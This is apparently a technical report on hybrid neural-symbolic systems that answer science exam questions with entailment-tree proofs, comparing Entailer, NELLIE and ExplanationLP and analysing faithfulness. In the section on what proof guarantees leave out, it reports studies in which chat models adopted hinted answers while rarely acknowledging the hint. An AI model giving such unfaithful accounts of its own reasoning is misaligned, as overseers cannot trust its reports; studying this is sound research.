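# Hybrid neural and symbolic reasoning for science question answering: what explainable multi-hop proofs add and what they fail to deliver

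## Science questions, entailment trees and what "faithful" means

Explainable question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds programs that give a reason with each answer. One family of these programs answers school science exam questions. For each question, the program builds a proof from ordinary English sentences, arranged in a small tree where simple facts at the bottom lead up to the answer at the top. These programs are hybrids in which neural networks write and judge the individual steps, and a search procedure from older, symbolic artificial intelligence puts the steps together. It is hard to settle whether such a proof explains how the program arrived at its answer, partly because researchers have used the same words to mean different things.

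A typical question asks which of four items conducts electricity: a lego brick, a suit of armor, a wooden table or a T-shirt. The right answer is the suit of armor, and a short tree shows why:

- A suit of armor conducts electricity.
  - A suit of armor is made of metal.
    - A suit of armor is made of steel.
    - Steel is a metal.
  - Metal conducts electricity.

The top line is the *hypothesis*, which restates the question and one candidate answer as a single statement. A system usually writes one hypothesis per option and tries to prove them all, including the one about the T-shirt. The sentences indented directly under a statement are its *premises*, which are offered in support of it. A statement and its premises together form a *decomposition*, so this tree contains two. The sentences with nothing under them are the leaves, and the whole structure is an *entailment tree*.

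At every step, the premises are supposed to *entail* the conclusion. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) counts a step as an entailment if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than logical deduction. A logician could object that the armor tree never states that an object conducts whatever its material conducts, but most people would accept the omission.

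How much may go unstated is a matter of judgement. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, wrote scored examples for language models to imitate. They gave five out of five to the premises that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts electricity, but only two to the premises that a suit of armor is made of iron and that iron is a metal, because the second pair doesn't mention conduction. They also complain that the field had long lacked a clear protocol for such decisions. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, a paper on one of the hybrid systems, concede that the definition is imprecise and that this adds noise to their training data.

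The armor question also requires *multi-hop* reasoning, which *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes as combining two or more pieces of knowledge. Someone who knows that metal conducts electricity still can't answer the question without knowing what armor is made of.

### Questions, facts and trees

The armor example comes from *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), which introduced OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 four-way multiple-choice questions modelled on open-book exams. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. To write a question, a crowdworker looked at one fact from the book, thought of a second, everyday fact that would combine with it, and turned the result into a question with three wrong options. The book alone is therefore usually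 not enough to answer a question, and in a sample of 100 questions, 21 could be answered without the science fact that had inspired them.

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of 7,787 questions from standardized tests for pupils of roughly 8 to 13. Its Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searches web text for a sentence that resembles the question plus an answer, and the other counts which words tend to occur together. For example, the Challenge Set includes a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence puts it that way, and "mineral" occurs more often near "hardness". A question about what a barometer measures is excluded because many sentences on the web link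 barometers to air pressure.

Grade-school science questions are no longer difficult for the strongest language models, but researchers still use the Challenge Set to compare smaller ones, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

The facts for the proofs mostly come from WorldTree. *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) describes its second version, which contains 9,216 short statements in 66 tables and hand-written explanations for 5,114 ARC questions. An explanation uses about six facts on average and sometimes as many as sixteen, because the annotators wanted a five-year-old to be able to follow it and so included facts as basic as trees being a kind of plant. But the facts in an explanation are linked only by the words they share, and nothing indicates which facts follow from which.

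EntailmentBank fills that gap. Dalvi and colleagues trained three annotators to arrange WorldTree facts into entailment trees, writing the intermediate conclusions and adding any missing facts. They produced 1,840 trees for ARC questions, with 5,881 steps in total. A tree took about twenty minutes, and the whole set took about 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps, but half of the trees have only one or two steps, so much of the collection is no deeper than the armor example.

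### From hand-written rules to neural ones

Answering by proof is much older than any of this. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s held facts and if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand in consultation with specialists; MYCIN, built at Stanford in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections in this way. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, which presents another of the hybrid systems, explain the method with a toy program about diseases. The program holds two facts, that influenza is contagious and that influenza is another name for flu. It also has one rule:

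Contagious(X) ⇐ OtherName(X, Y) ∧ Contagious(Y)

In words, X is contagious if Y is another name for X and Y is contagious. To test whether flu is contagious, the program looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the query, substitutes "flu" for X, and tries to prove the two conditions on the right. Both match stored facts, so the proof is complete. This search from a conclusion back to the conditions that would prove it is called *backward chaining*.

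A proof of this kind fully records how the program got its answer, because the program did nothing except apply the rules listed in the proof. But somebody had to write every rule, and symbols had to match exactly. Without the fact about the two names, the toy program can no longer answer the question about flu. Exam questions in free English, which can phrase one fact in dozens of ways, are close to a worst case for such a system. Translating the English into formal logic first doesn't solve the problem, because broad everyday language is hard to translate reliably.

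Hybrin systems keep the backward search but leave the facts as English sentences. Instead of using a stored rule, a neural network proposes premises for the current hypothesis, and another neural model, an *entailment classifier*, scores whether those premises entail it. This removes the need to write rules and handles variation in wording. But each step of the proof now depends on a network whose internal workings the proof doesn't show, so the proof is no longer automatically a full record of how the system reached its answer.

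### Five properties of an explained answer

Jansen and colleagues remark that the facts a multi-hop system puts together can serve both as a record of its reasoning and as an explanation, for people, of why the answer is right. A proof may be good at one of these jobs and useless at the other. To keep such cases apart, it helps to put five separate questions to any answer that comes with a proof:

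1. Is the answer correct?
2. Are the leaves true, or at least *grounded*, meaning that an outside collection of facts supports them?
3. Is each step valid?
4. Do people find the explanation convincing?
5. Does the explanation reflect the computation that produced the answer?

Correctness, true premises and valid steps come apart easily. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BaRDa*, built a dataset of 3,000 single steps for this purpose. They call a step valid if a person who supposed the premises true would reasonably accept the conclusion, so a false premise does not count against the step. Their illustrations happen to use armor as well:

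| Premises | Conclusion | Conclusion true? | Premises all true? | Step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | Armor conducts electricity | yes | yes | yes |
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts heat | Armor conducts electricity | yes | yes | no |
| Armor is made of wood; wood conducts electricity | Armor conducts electricity | yes | no | yes |
| Armor is made of wood; wood conducts heat | Armor conducts electricity | yes | no | no |
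| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts water | Armor conducts water | no | no | yes |
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | Armor conducts water | no | yes | no |

The table has no row for a valid step from true premises to a false conclusion, which deductive logic rules out. The looser standard of entailment allows it, and Tafjord and colleagues found an example among Entailer's mistakes. The premises are that fruits often have seeds inside them and that a strawberry is a kind of fruit, and the conclusion is that strawberries often have seeds inside them. Both premises are true and people often make this kind of inference, but the conclusion is false because a strawberry's seeds are on the outside.

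A leaf can also be grounded in the collection but false, or true but missing from it. *BaRDa*'s introductory examples label "copper is magnetic" as true, while *Entailer*, by the same three researchers, uses the sentence to illustrate a false belief that a user would need to correct. A system that took its facts from *BaRDa* could give a fully grounded proof that a penny is magnetic.

An argument can have true premises and a valid step and still be unconvincing. One worked example from Weir, Sanders and colleagues supports the claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity with two premises, that metal conducts electricity and that a suit of armor conducts electricity. The conclusion follows trivially because it repeats the second premise, and the pair of premises scored two out of five. An explanation can also be convincing but false. Entailer once answered that desert plants grow closer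 together because deserts hold little water and scarcity forces plants together to conserve it. The second premise is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the premises and the sentences read smoothly, so a reader who knows little about deserts might well accept the explanation.

The remaining issue is whether the tree is linked to the computation that produced the answer. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a small network on only the four answer options in OpenBookQA, without the questions, and it chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Suppose that such a network picks the suit of armor, and a separate program then prints the armor tree. The answer is correct, the leaves are true, the steps are valid and the tree is convincing, but it has nothing to do with why the network picked that option. An explanation produced for an answer that was already fixed is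 called *post-hoc*.

A proof can also be faithful but unpersuasive. Entailer answered another question by claiming that new leaves begin to grow in fall, from the premises that old leaves begin to fall in that season and that new leaves begin to grow. The answer is wrong, the step is invalid, and few readers would find the proof persuasive. Yet Entailer did choose that answer because its proof outscored the proofs for the other options. This bad proof is more useful to an engineer repairing the system than a polished post-hoc one, because it shows which step went wrong.

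### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers most often use the word "faithful" for the link to the computation, but they disagree on what it means. In its abstract, *Entailer* calls a chain of reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it. This is a relation among sentences, so anyone could check it without access to the system. The abstract uses "truthful" for a chain that reflects the system's own beliefs, where a belief is a statement to which the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

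Later in the paper, Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" differently. They call the proofs faithful explanations of why the system chose an answer, because it always chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof. They note that this guarantee no longer holds if the system can also choose an answer by its direct score, which is the model's confidence in a hypothesis without any proof. The proof for the answer about fall leaves is faithful only in this sense, because it determined the choice even though the answer does not follow from it. Weir, Clark and Van Durme use the word in another sense when they call NELLIE faithful by design. In that context, it means faithful to underlying knowledge, as opposed to hallucinated, and so is close in meaning to "grounded".

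Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already tried to define the term in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and they use "plausibility" for how convincing people find it. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this situation.

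Their definition rules out two kinds of evidence for faithfulness. Human ratings cannot establish it, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Comparison with human-written references cannot establish it either, because the references show what the model should do, while a faithful explanation must also account for the model's errors. By this standard, the EntailmentBank trees can help test only whether an explanation is plausible. Annotators wrote them for answers they already knew were right, without using any system's computation.

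Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of calling a system "inherently interpretable" because of its design. They think this claim needs testing like any other. Their example is attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weight different parts of its input. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that.

Whether Entailer is faithful in their sense depends on what counts as "the model". If it is the whole system, including the search procedure, the proof has a strong claim to being faithful, because the system picks an answer by comparing proof scores. If it is only the neural network inside, the claim is much weaker. For example, the network gives a score of 0.998 to the step from "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal" to "a paperclip is made of metal". The proof includes this step but not how the network computed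 the score.

This report coins two terms to keep these claims apart. An explanation has *system-level faithfulness* if the system chose its answer because of the proof shown to the reader. It has *component-level faithfulness* if the steps shown also explain why the neural parts proposed and scored those steps as they did. The terms fit with Jacovi and Goldberg's call to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, though they meant degrees across tasks and inputs, while the degrees here run from the whole system to its neural parts.

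The closest published concept to component-level faithfulness is the "module-wise faithfulness" of Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They studied networks that turn a sentence such as "all the dogs are black" into a readable program that finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Each operation is a small neural module. When trained only on final answers, the modules did not perform the operations they were named for. In one case, the module for finding dogs missed a dog in the picture because it had taken over part of the filtering step. The final answer was still correct, but the program would have misled a reader about how the network reached it.

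Module-wise faithfulness means that a module's output is what a person would expect from its name. Component-level faithfulness requires more, since an entailment classifier could return the right verdict on a step for reasons that have little to do with the premises. There is some evidence that this happens. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord had noticed that models tend to approve a step when all the sentences in it are true, and they used their dataset to measure the effect. GPT-4 judged 92.1% of steps correctly when the step was valid and all its sentences were true, and 90.0% when the step was invalid and at least one sentence was false. When the step was invalid but every sentence was true, as in the inference that armor conducts electricity because metal conducts heat, it judged only 42.1% correctly.

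If an entailment classifier has the same tendency, it may score the armor step highly because the conclusion is a familiar truth. The tree would then misrepresent why the step scored highly, since it presents the premises as grounds for the conclusion. The evidence is indirect, because the test used GPT-4 answering prompts in 2023, not a classifier inside a hybrid. The groups of steps were also not matched item by item, so some of the gap may come from differences between the items.

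## What proof-search designs guarantee: Entailer and NELLIE

Entailer and NELLIE both answer a question by searching for a proof of every option and choosing the option whose proof scores highest. This design is attractive because the proof helps determine the answer. How much this guarantees depends on the details of the two algorithms, especially what goes into a proof's score.

### How Entailer builds a proof

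Entailer first uses a separately trained network to turn each answer option into a hypothesis, then runs the same procedure on every hypothesis.

Most of the work falls to a single network with 11 billion parameters, a version of the language model T5. Tafjord and colleagues trained it to do three jobs:

- Given a hypothesis, it writes premises that might entail it.
- Given any statement, it returns a direct score from 0 to 1 for whether the statement is true.
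- Given a hypothesis and its premises, it returns a step score from 0 to 1 for whether the premises entail the hypothesis.

To build one step, Entailer has the network write several sets of premises, six for the top hypothesis in its best configuration. It throws out any set in which a premise or the step itself scores below 0.5. It then multiplies the premise and step scores together for each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.

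The premises can then have premises of their own, which makes the scoring rule recursive. For a statement N with premises p₁ to pₙ:

proof score(N) = score(p₁) × … × score(pₙ) × step score(p₁ … pₙ ⊢ N)

score(N) = the larger of direct score(N) and proof score(N)

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". A statement's score is the higher of the score the network assigns it directly and the score its best proof gives it.

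Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the armor hypothesis has a direct score of 0.60. The network proposes two premises, that a suit of armor is made of metal (0.98) and that metal conducts electricity (0.97). The inference from these premises to the hypothesis scores 0.95. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the proof makes a doubtful hypothesis fairly credible. Tafjord and colleagues give the armor question as a real example in which Entailer was not confident in the conclusion but was confident in both premises.

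Entailer next tries to prove the premises. Suppose it splits "a suit of armor is made of metal" into "a suit of armor is made of steel" (0.99) and "steel is a metal" (0.995), with a step score of 0.99. The product, about 0.975, is below the premise's direct score of 0.98, so Entailer discards the sub-proof and the premise stays a leaf. If the direct score had been only 0.90, Entailer would have kept the sub-proof, raising the score of the whole tree from 0.83 to 0.90. A statement therefore needs no confirmation from an outside source to become a leaf. It becomes one when the network scores it higher directly than through a proof, or when the tree reaches its maximum depth, which was three steps in the deepest version tested.

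Entailer's search is less thorough than the formula may suggest. At each statement, it picks one set of premises by their direct scores and only then tries to prove those premises. It doesn't search for proofs of the premises in rejected sets, even though such proofs could raise those sets' scores.

### How NELLIE searches for facts

NELLIE, which Weir, Clark and Van Durme published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 after a first version in 2022, keeps more of the older technology. Its search runs in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and a built-in engine does the backward chaining. A traditional expert system might need hundreds of rules about the subject. NELLIE has three, and none of them mentions science:

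1. To prove a statement, retrieve a fact that entails it.
2. To prove a statement, generate two premises that together entail it, and prove both.
3. To prove a statement, retrieve a fact to serve as one premise, generate a second premise so that the two together entail the statement, and prove the second.

Weir, Clark and Van Durme call these meta-rules because they govern how a proof may proceed, while neural networks supply the content. The system tries to look up a statement before trying to break it down.

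The armor question suits the third rule. NELLIE can retrieve "metal conducts electricity" from WorldTree, so its generator has to supply only the missing link, that a suit of armor is made of metal. But that link also needs support, and WorldTree covers elementary science and does not include everyday facts of this kind. Unless somebody adds the fact to the collection, NELLIE has to find another proof or the search fails. Entailer would have accepted the sentence based on its direct score alone.

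NELLIE retrieves facts with a network that converts each sentence into a list of numbers and is trained to place a hypothesis close to the facts that support it. It fetches the 15 facts nearest the hypothesis. It also treats the opening sentences of the question as a fact, because some questions describe a situation that the proof must use. A leaf may therefore rest on the question rather than on WorldTree.

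NELLIE matches a statement to a stored fact if entailment classifiers label the fact as entailing the statement, and it uses one classifier's confidence as the score of the match. This lets it match "flu" with "influenza", which exact symbol matching can't do, but it also allows mistakes that no traditional expert system would make. In one published error, NELLIE matched "saw requires light" to the stored fact that seeing requires light, and used the match to prove that cutting wood with a saw requires light.

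Proposing good premises is harder than checking them, since most reasonable ways of splitting a hypothesis produce sentences that the collection cannot support. NELLIE therefore generates about 120 candidate decompositions for every statement it tries to break down. It writes forty freely, forty using templates from WorldTree's tables, such as "___ is a kind of ___" or "___ made of ___", and forty starting from retrieved facts, as in the third rule. To choose the templates, NELLIE finds the ten training questions worded most like the hypothesis and checks which tables supplied the facts in their hand-written explanations.

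Several filters then remove some of the candidates. Entailment classifiers check whether the two premises entail the hypothesis, and a test adapted from Entailer discards the pair if a network rates either premise as more likely false than true. When Weir, Clark and Van Durme tuned the system, the entailment threshold was one of the two most important settings. A low threshold let through too many bad proofs, and a high one left none.

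NELLIE gives a finished proof the lowest score found anywhere in it. Further steps can't raise that score, so NELLIE can abandon a branch as soon as it falls below the best proof so far. It searches for at most three minutes per answer option. If it finds no proof for any option, it gives no answer, which counts as wrong.

### What the two scoring rules reward

Take a proof with two premises and one step, and suppose that the three scores are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.91. Entailer's rule multiplies them and gives 0.74. NELLIE's rule takes the lowest and gives 0.88. The difference in level doesn't matter, since each system compares proofs only with its own, but the two rules can also rank the same proofs differently. The following scores are all invented:

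| Scores in the proof | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Ten scores of 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The product favors short proofs. Every extra part lowers it, even a strong one, so the proof with ten strong parts comes last. A proof with a weak part can still rank high if its other parts are nearly certain, which is why the proof with a score of 0.80 comes first. If the scores were probabilities and the errors were independent, the product would be the probability that every part is right. But in Entailer one network produces all the scores, and its errors on related sentences are unlikely to be independent.

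The minimum score doesn't depend on a proof's length, and a single weak part is enough to lower it. Weir, Sanders and colleagues also use the minimum to grade whole trees, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. But the minimum ignores every other score, so a proof with three equally mediocre scores ties with one that has the same score in one place and higher scores in the other two.

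Changing any score in an Entailer proof changes the total, whereas only the weakest score in a NELLIE proof counts when comparing answer options. To understand why one option narrowly beat another in NELLIE, a reader would need to know which part of the proof was weakest, and the sentences in the tree alone don't show that.

### Whether the proof decides the answer

The claim that Entailer is faithful at the system level rests on its rule of always choosing the answer with the highest-scoring proof. Jacovi and Goldberg would want that claim tested, and it may fail because Entailer gives a statement the larger of its direct score and its proof score. If that applied to the hypothesis at the top of the tree, an option with a high direct score could win with a poor proof, and the tree would play no part in the choice.

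The full algorithm, in the appendix of the Entailer paper, rules this out. For the top hypothesis, Entailer must build at least one proof step and return the proof score, even when the direct score is higher. Direct scores still count for the premises, but the direct score of the hypothesis cannot decide the answer. The claim of system-level faithfulness therefore holds for the basic system.

Because of this exception, Entailer must build a proof step and rely on its score even when the proof adds little. Tafjord and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. The network is already very confident that this is true, and the premises that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass add little support.

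Tafjord and colleagues also tested a combined version, which compares the best direct answer with the best proof-based answer and chooses the one with higher confidence. The chosen answer was not the one with the highest-scoring proof on 16.8% of the OpenBookQA test questions (84 of 500) and 14.2% of those in QuaRTz, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, such as how a change in one quantity affects another. For those answers, a proof would be a post-hoc explanation, even if it looked sensible. The combination did not significantly improve accuracy in return.

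These percentages probably understate the influence of the direct scores, because they count only the questions on which the chosen answer differed from the best-proved one. On some of the other questions, the direct score may have been higher than the proof score and determined the choice, even though the proof favored the same answer.

Subramanian and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in their modular networks for answering questions about a text. One module could extract the answer from the passage without using any of the readable operations. A program consisting only of that module explained nothing, and the more readable modules received less training as a result. Entailer's exception for the top hypothesis blocks the equivalent shortcut.

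The direct score can still affect the answer indirectly. Suppose that a wrong option has a direct score of 0.93, and that the network proposes a premise that repeats the hypothesis in slightly different words. That premise will also score about 0.93. With a harmless second premise at 0.99 and a step at 0.99, the proof scores 0.91 and beats the armor proof at 0.90, even though it only passes on the network's confidence in the hypothesis. These numbers are invented, but Tafjord and colleagues list near-tautologies of this type among Entailer's errors.

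NELLIE is better protected than Entailer because it never computes a direct score for the top hypothesis, and a premise that repeats the hypothesis still needs a supporting fact. When NELLIE gives an answer, it comes from the highest-scoring proof, so NELLIE also has system-level faithfulness.

In both systems, however, the winning proof only partly explains the choice. Entailer picks the suit of armor at 0.90 because the best proofs for the wooden table, the lego brick and the T-shirt each scored lower. A reader who sees only the winning tree doesn't learn how much lower. The omission matters more in NELLIE, whose most common failure is to find no proof of the right option. A wrong option can then win with a mediocre proof, and the winning tree doesn't show that the right option had none.

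### What the guarantee leaves out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements for a faithful explanation. They wrote them for chain-of-thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers, but the requirements apply to proofs too:

- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
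- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the reasoning shown, and not on some other factor.
- *Completeness*: the explanation discloses all the critical causes.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the normal standards for good reasoning. They apply this one less strictly, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

Proof search has a clear advantage on causal dependence, because a chain-of-thought model can write one line of reasoning and base its answer on another. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. This mismatch can't occur in the final choice that Entailer and NELLIE make, because a fixed procedure compares the proof scores. A hint could still affect those scores, since NELLIE's filters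 receive the question text along with the premises.

The proofs fall short on completeness because the tree can omit causes that matter to the answer. Omitting the arithmetic inside a network is acceptable, since Barez and colleagues don't require an explanation to include every internal computation.

Before the search begins, NELLIE uses Entailer's network to turn answer options into hypotheses, and this rewriting can change their meaning. In an example from the NELLIE paper, a question asks for an unfavorable effect of using ethanol as a fuel, and one option is "decreased cost of fuel production". The resulting hypothesis, "Using ethanol has an unfavorable effect on the cost of fuel", suggests a rise in cost rather than a fall, so even a perfect proof of it would support a different claim from the one in the option. The designers also tried another rewriting method, but it tended to produce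 true statements even for wrong options, and accuracy dropped by more than ten points.

The leaves also depend on hidden judgements. In Entailer, a leaf's score is the network's confidence in a sentence, and the tree doesn't justify that score. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the network sometimes rates contradictory statements as true, which makes it unclear what to count as its beliefs. NELLIE is better here because a reader can look up the supporting fact, but a classifier still judges whether that fact supports the leaf, as in the saw example.

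The step scores are the most serious gap, because a classifier may approve a step for its familiar conclusion, whatever the premises. GPT-4 showed signs of this in *BaRDa*, and newer models show the same tendency. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Some were valid and some invalid, and the conclusions were true in some and false in others. When they asked for an immediate verdict on validity, Qwen2.5-32B gave these results:

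| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% correct | 60.9% correct |
| Invalid | 67.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

The model did well when truth and validity agreed and much worse when they conflicted. Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over the arguments it classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The two directions were similar, scoring between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical, while similarities with the directions for two unrelated control tasks stayed below 0.2 in absolute value. Adding the truth direction to a model's activity could also change whether it classified an argument as valid. This shows that the two judgements are partly the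 same inside the model, as well as correlated in its answers.

The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B, an index of the bias fell from 0.348 to 0.096, where 0 means plausibility has no influence on the verdict. Entailer's step scorer doesn't reason in writing first, so the condition without written reasoning is the closer comparison. Even that condition is only indirect evidence about Entailer, because Tafjord and colleagues trained their network specifically to score steps, and the Qwen models had no such training.

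That training may have helped less than hoped. The valid steps came mainly from EntailmentBank, where the trees support correct answers, so their conclusions are true. To obtain invalid steps, Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of the network to generate proofs for wrong answers and had crowdworkers label them. One such proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers could mark that step as valid and its second premise as false, which teaches the network that a false conclusion doesn't make a step invalid. But this procedure yields hardly any invalid steps with true conclusions. A network could learn to approve every step with a true conclusion and make few training errors as a result. When Clark and colleagues assembled *BaRDa* a year later, they added 500 machine-written steps that were invalid although all the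 statements were true, to balance the set.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias" in language models, which tend to affirm a conclusion that their training text supports, regardless of the premise. The paper speculates that older entailment models, trained on labelled examples, may have the same bias.

Some designs try to keep such knowledge out of the reasoning step. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a system that works forward from given statements. One network selects statements, and another draws a conclusion from them without access to the question, so that it can't go straight to the answer. This precaution is difficult in backward chaining, because the search starts from the hypothesis and the classifier needs the hypothesis to judge whether the premises entail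 it. The classifier could therefore always base its judgment on the hypothesis alone.

The step scores do not appear to match expert judgments well. Weir, Sanders and colleagues compared several classifiers with expert labels on 267 decompositions for ARC questions. They scored each classifier from 0 to 100, combining the share of accepted steps that were good with the share of good steps that were accepted, and gave more weight to the first. Entailer's model scored 48, and two classifiers from NELLIE scored 43 and 37. Part of the shortfall reflects a difference in standards, because the experts also marked down false and redundant premises, which Entailer's step score is supposed to ignore. Even so, a classifier trained to the experts' standard scored 66, so there was considerable room for improvement.

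A weak classifier does more damage inside a search than on a test, because the search gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad decompositions and its errors are independent. If Entailer tries six bad decompositions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26%. If NELLIE tries 120, the chance is more than 99%. The real risk is smaller, since NELLIE uses several filters and also requires facts for the leaves, but the more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is that the surviving one was accepted by mistake. Weir, Sanders and colleagues prefer strict classifiers because a false acceptance can spread through the rest of the search.

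Weir, Clark and Van Durme estimate that Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen decompositions for a question, while NELLIE must consider hundreds or thousands to find a proof that the facts fully support. The reader sees only the finished tree, which doesn't show how many decompositions were tried or why the network proposed these premises and not others. In Entailer, the network that writes the premises also scores them, and in NELLIE the generator also does some of the checking, so an error in what a network has learned may lead it both to propose a bad premise and to approve it.

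Both systems also draw their proposals at random from the network's likely outputs, so two runs on the armor question can return different trees for the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg report a common test by which an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Proof search could fail this test. Calling it unfaithful seems too harsh, since each tree would accurately record what decided its own run. But because the trees can vary between runs, a single tree is a poor guide to how the system usually reaches an answer.

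### How far inspection can make up for this

The designers can reply that the hidden judgements are small and can each be inspected. Anyone can check whether metal conducts electricity, even though nobody can check how a network of 11 billion parameters arrived at "a suit of armor". Tafjord and colleagues describe the proofs as a window into the model's beliefs and illustrate the benefit with an imagined dialogue. Entailer outputs that a magnet can attract a penny, based on the false premise that copper is magnetic. The user corrects the premise, and Entailer runs again with the correction and reverses its answer.

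A reader can judge the proof as an argument without knowing why the network accepted it, because the network's reasons don't affect whether a premise is true or a step is valid. A reader who checks every sentence and every step has grounds to accept the answer without trusting the network. With NELLIE, the reader can also compare the proof's leaves with a written source.

Some evidence also suggests that training networks on small, named tasks makes them more likely to perform those tasks. Subramanian and colleagues found that their modules behaved much more as intended when training supervised the modules' own outputs as well as the final answers, with little loss of accuracy. Entailer and NELLIE train their networks on premises and steps from the outset. However, NELLIE's designers tuned its main settings for answer accuracy, which could favor a filter that accepts bad proofs of right answers.

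The reply is less convincing about explaining the computation. Inspecting a proof can reveal a false premise or an invalid step, but not that the classifier approved a valid step for the wrong reason. Some of the judgements are also larger than the reply implies. When a premise merely restates the hypothesis, the proof hasn't broken the question into easier ones, and the network still has to answer the original.

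This gap matters for the kind of correction that Tafjord and colleagues imagine. Correcting a false premise should change the network's output predictably if the step score depends on the premises, but if the score depends mostly on the conclusion, the system may still reach the same answer by another route. The proof tree looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the premises and recording what happens to the scores and the answer.

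## What other designs guarantee: selecting facts, planning steps and explaining afterwards

Entailer and NELLIE work backwards from a hypothesis. Other systems choose a whole set of facts at once, build a proof upwards from the facts, or write an explanation for an answer they are given. These designs differ a good deal in how well the explanation accounts for the answer.

### Choosing facts by optimization

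*Explainable Inference Over Grounding-Abstract Chains for Science Questions* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2021) presents ExplanationLP, which gathers facts for each answer option, finds the subset that best supports it, and chooses the option whose subset scores highest. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

ExplanationLP takes *abstract* facts, which state the science, from WorldTree. It takes *grounding* facts, which connect the science to the wording of the question, from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. In one multiple-choice question, the correct example of a force producing heat is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The abstract facts for this question include that friction causes the temperature of an object to increase, and the grounding facts include that a stick is an object and that friction is a force.

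The hypothesis and the retrieved facts form the nodes of a graph. ExplanationLP scores the nodes and the links between them on three properties:

- *Relevance*: an abstract fact scores higher the more closely its words and meaning match the hypothesis.
- *Cohesion*: a link between the hypothesis and a fact, or between a grounding fact and an abstract one, scores higher the more words the two sentences share.
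- *Diversity*: a link between two facts of the same type scores below zero if both match the same words in the hypothesis.

Cohesion is the number of content words two sentences share, divided by the number of content words in the longer one, counting only content words. "Friction is a force" has two content words and "friction causes the temperature of an object to increase" has five. They share one, so their cohesion is 1/5, or 0.2.

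Let yᵢ be 1 if the program selects node i and 0 if it doesn't, and let zᵢⱼ do the same for the link between i and j. With sᵢ and wᵢⱼ as the scores of nodes and links, and a and b as adjustable weights, the program looks for the selection that gives the largest value of

Ω = a · Σ sᵢyᵢ + b · Σ wᵢⱼzᵢⱼ

under these constraints:

| Constraint | In words |
|---|---|
| y = 1 for the hypothesis | The hypothesis is always in the selection. |
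| yᵢ ≤ Σ yⱼ over the neighbors of i | A selected node needs at least one selected neighbor that shares a word with it. |
| zᵢⱼ ≤ yᵢ, zᵢⱼ ≤ yⱼ, zᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ + yⱼ − 1 | A link counts exactly when both of its ends are selected. |
| Σ yᵢ ≤ 2 over the abstract facts | The selection has at most two abstract facts. |
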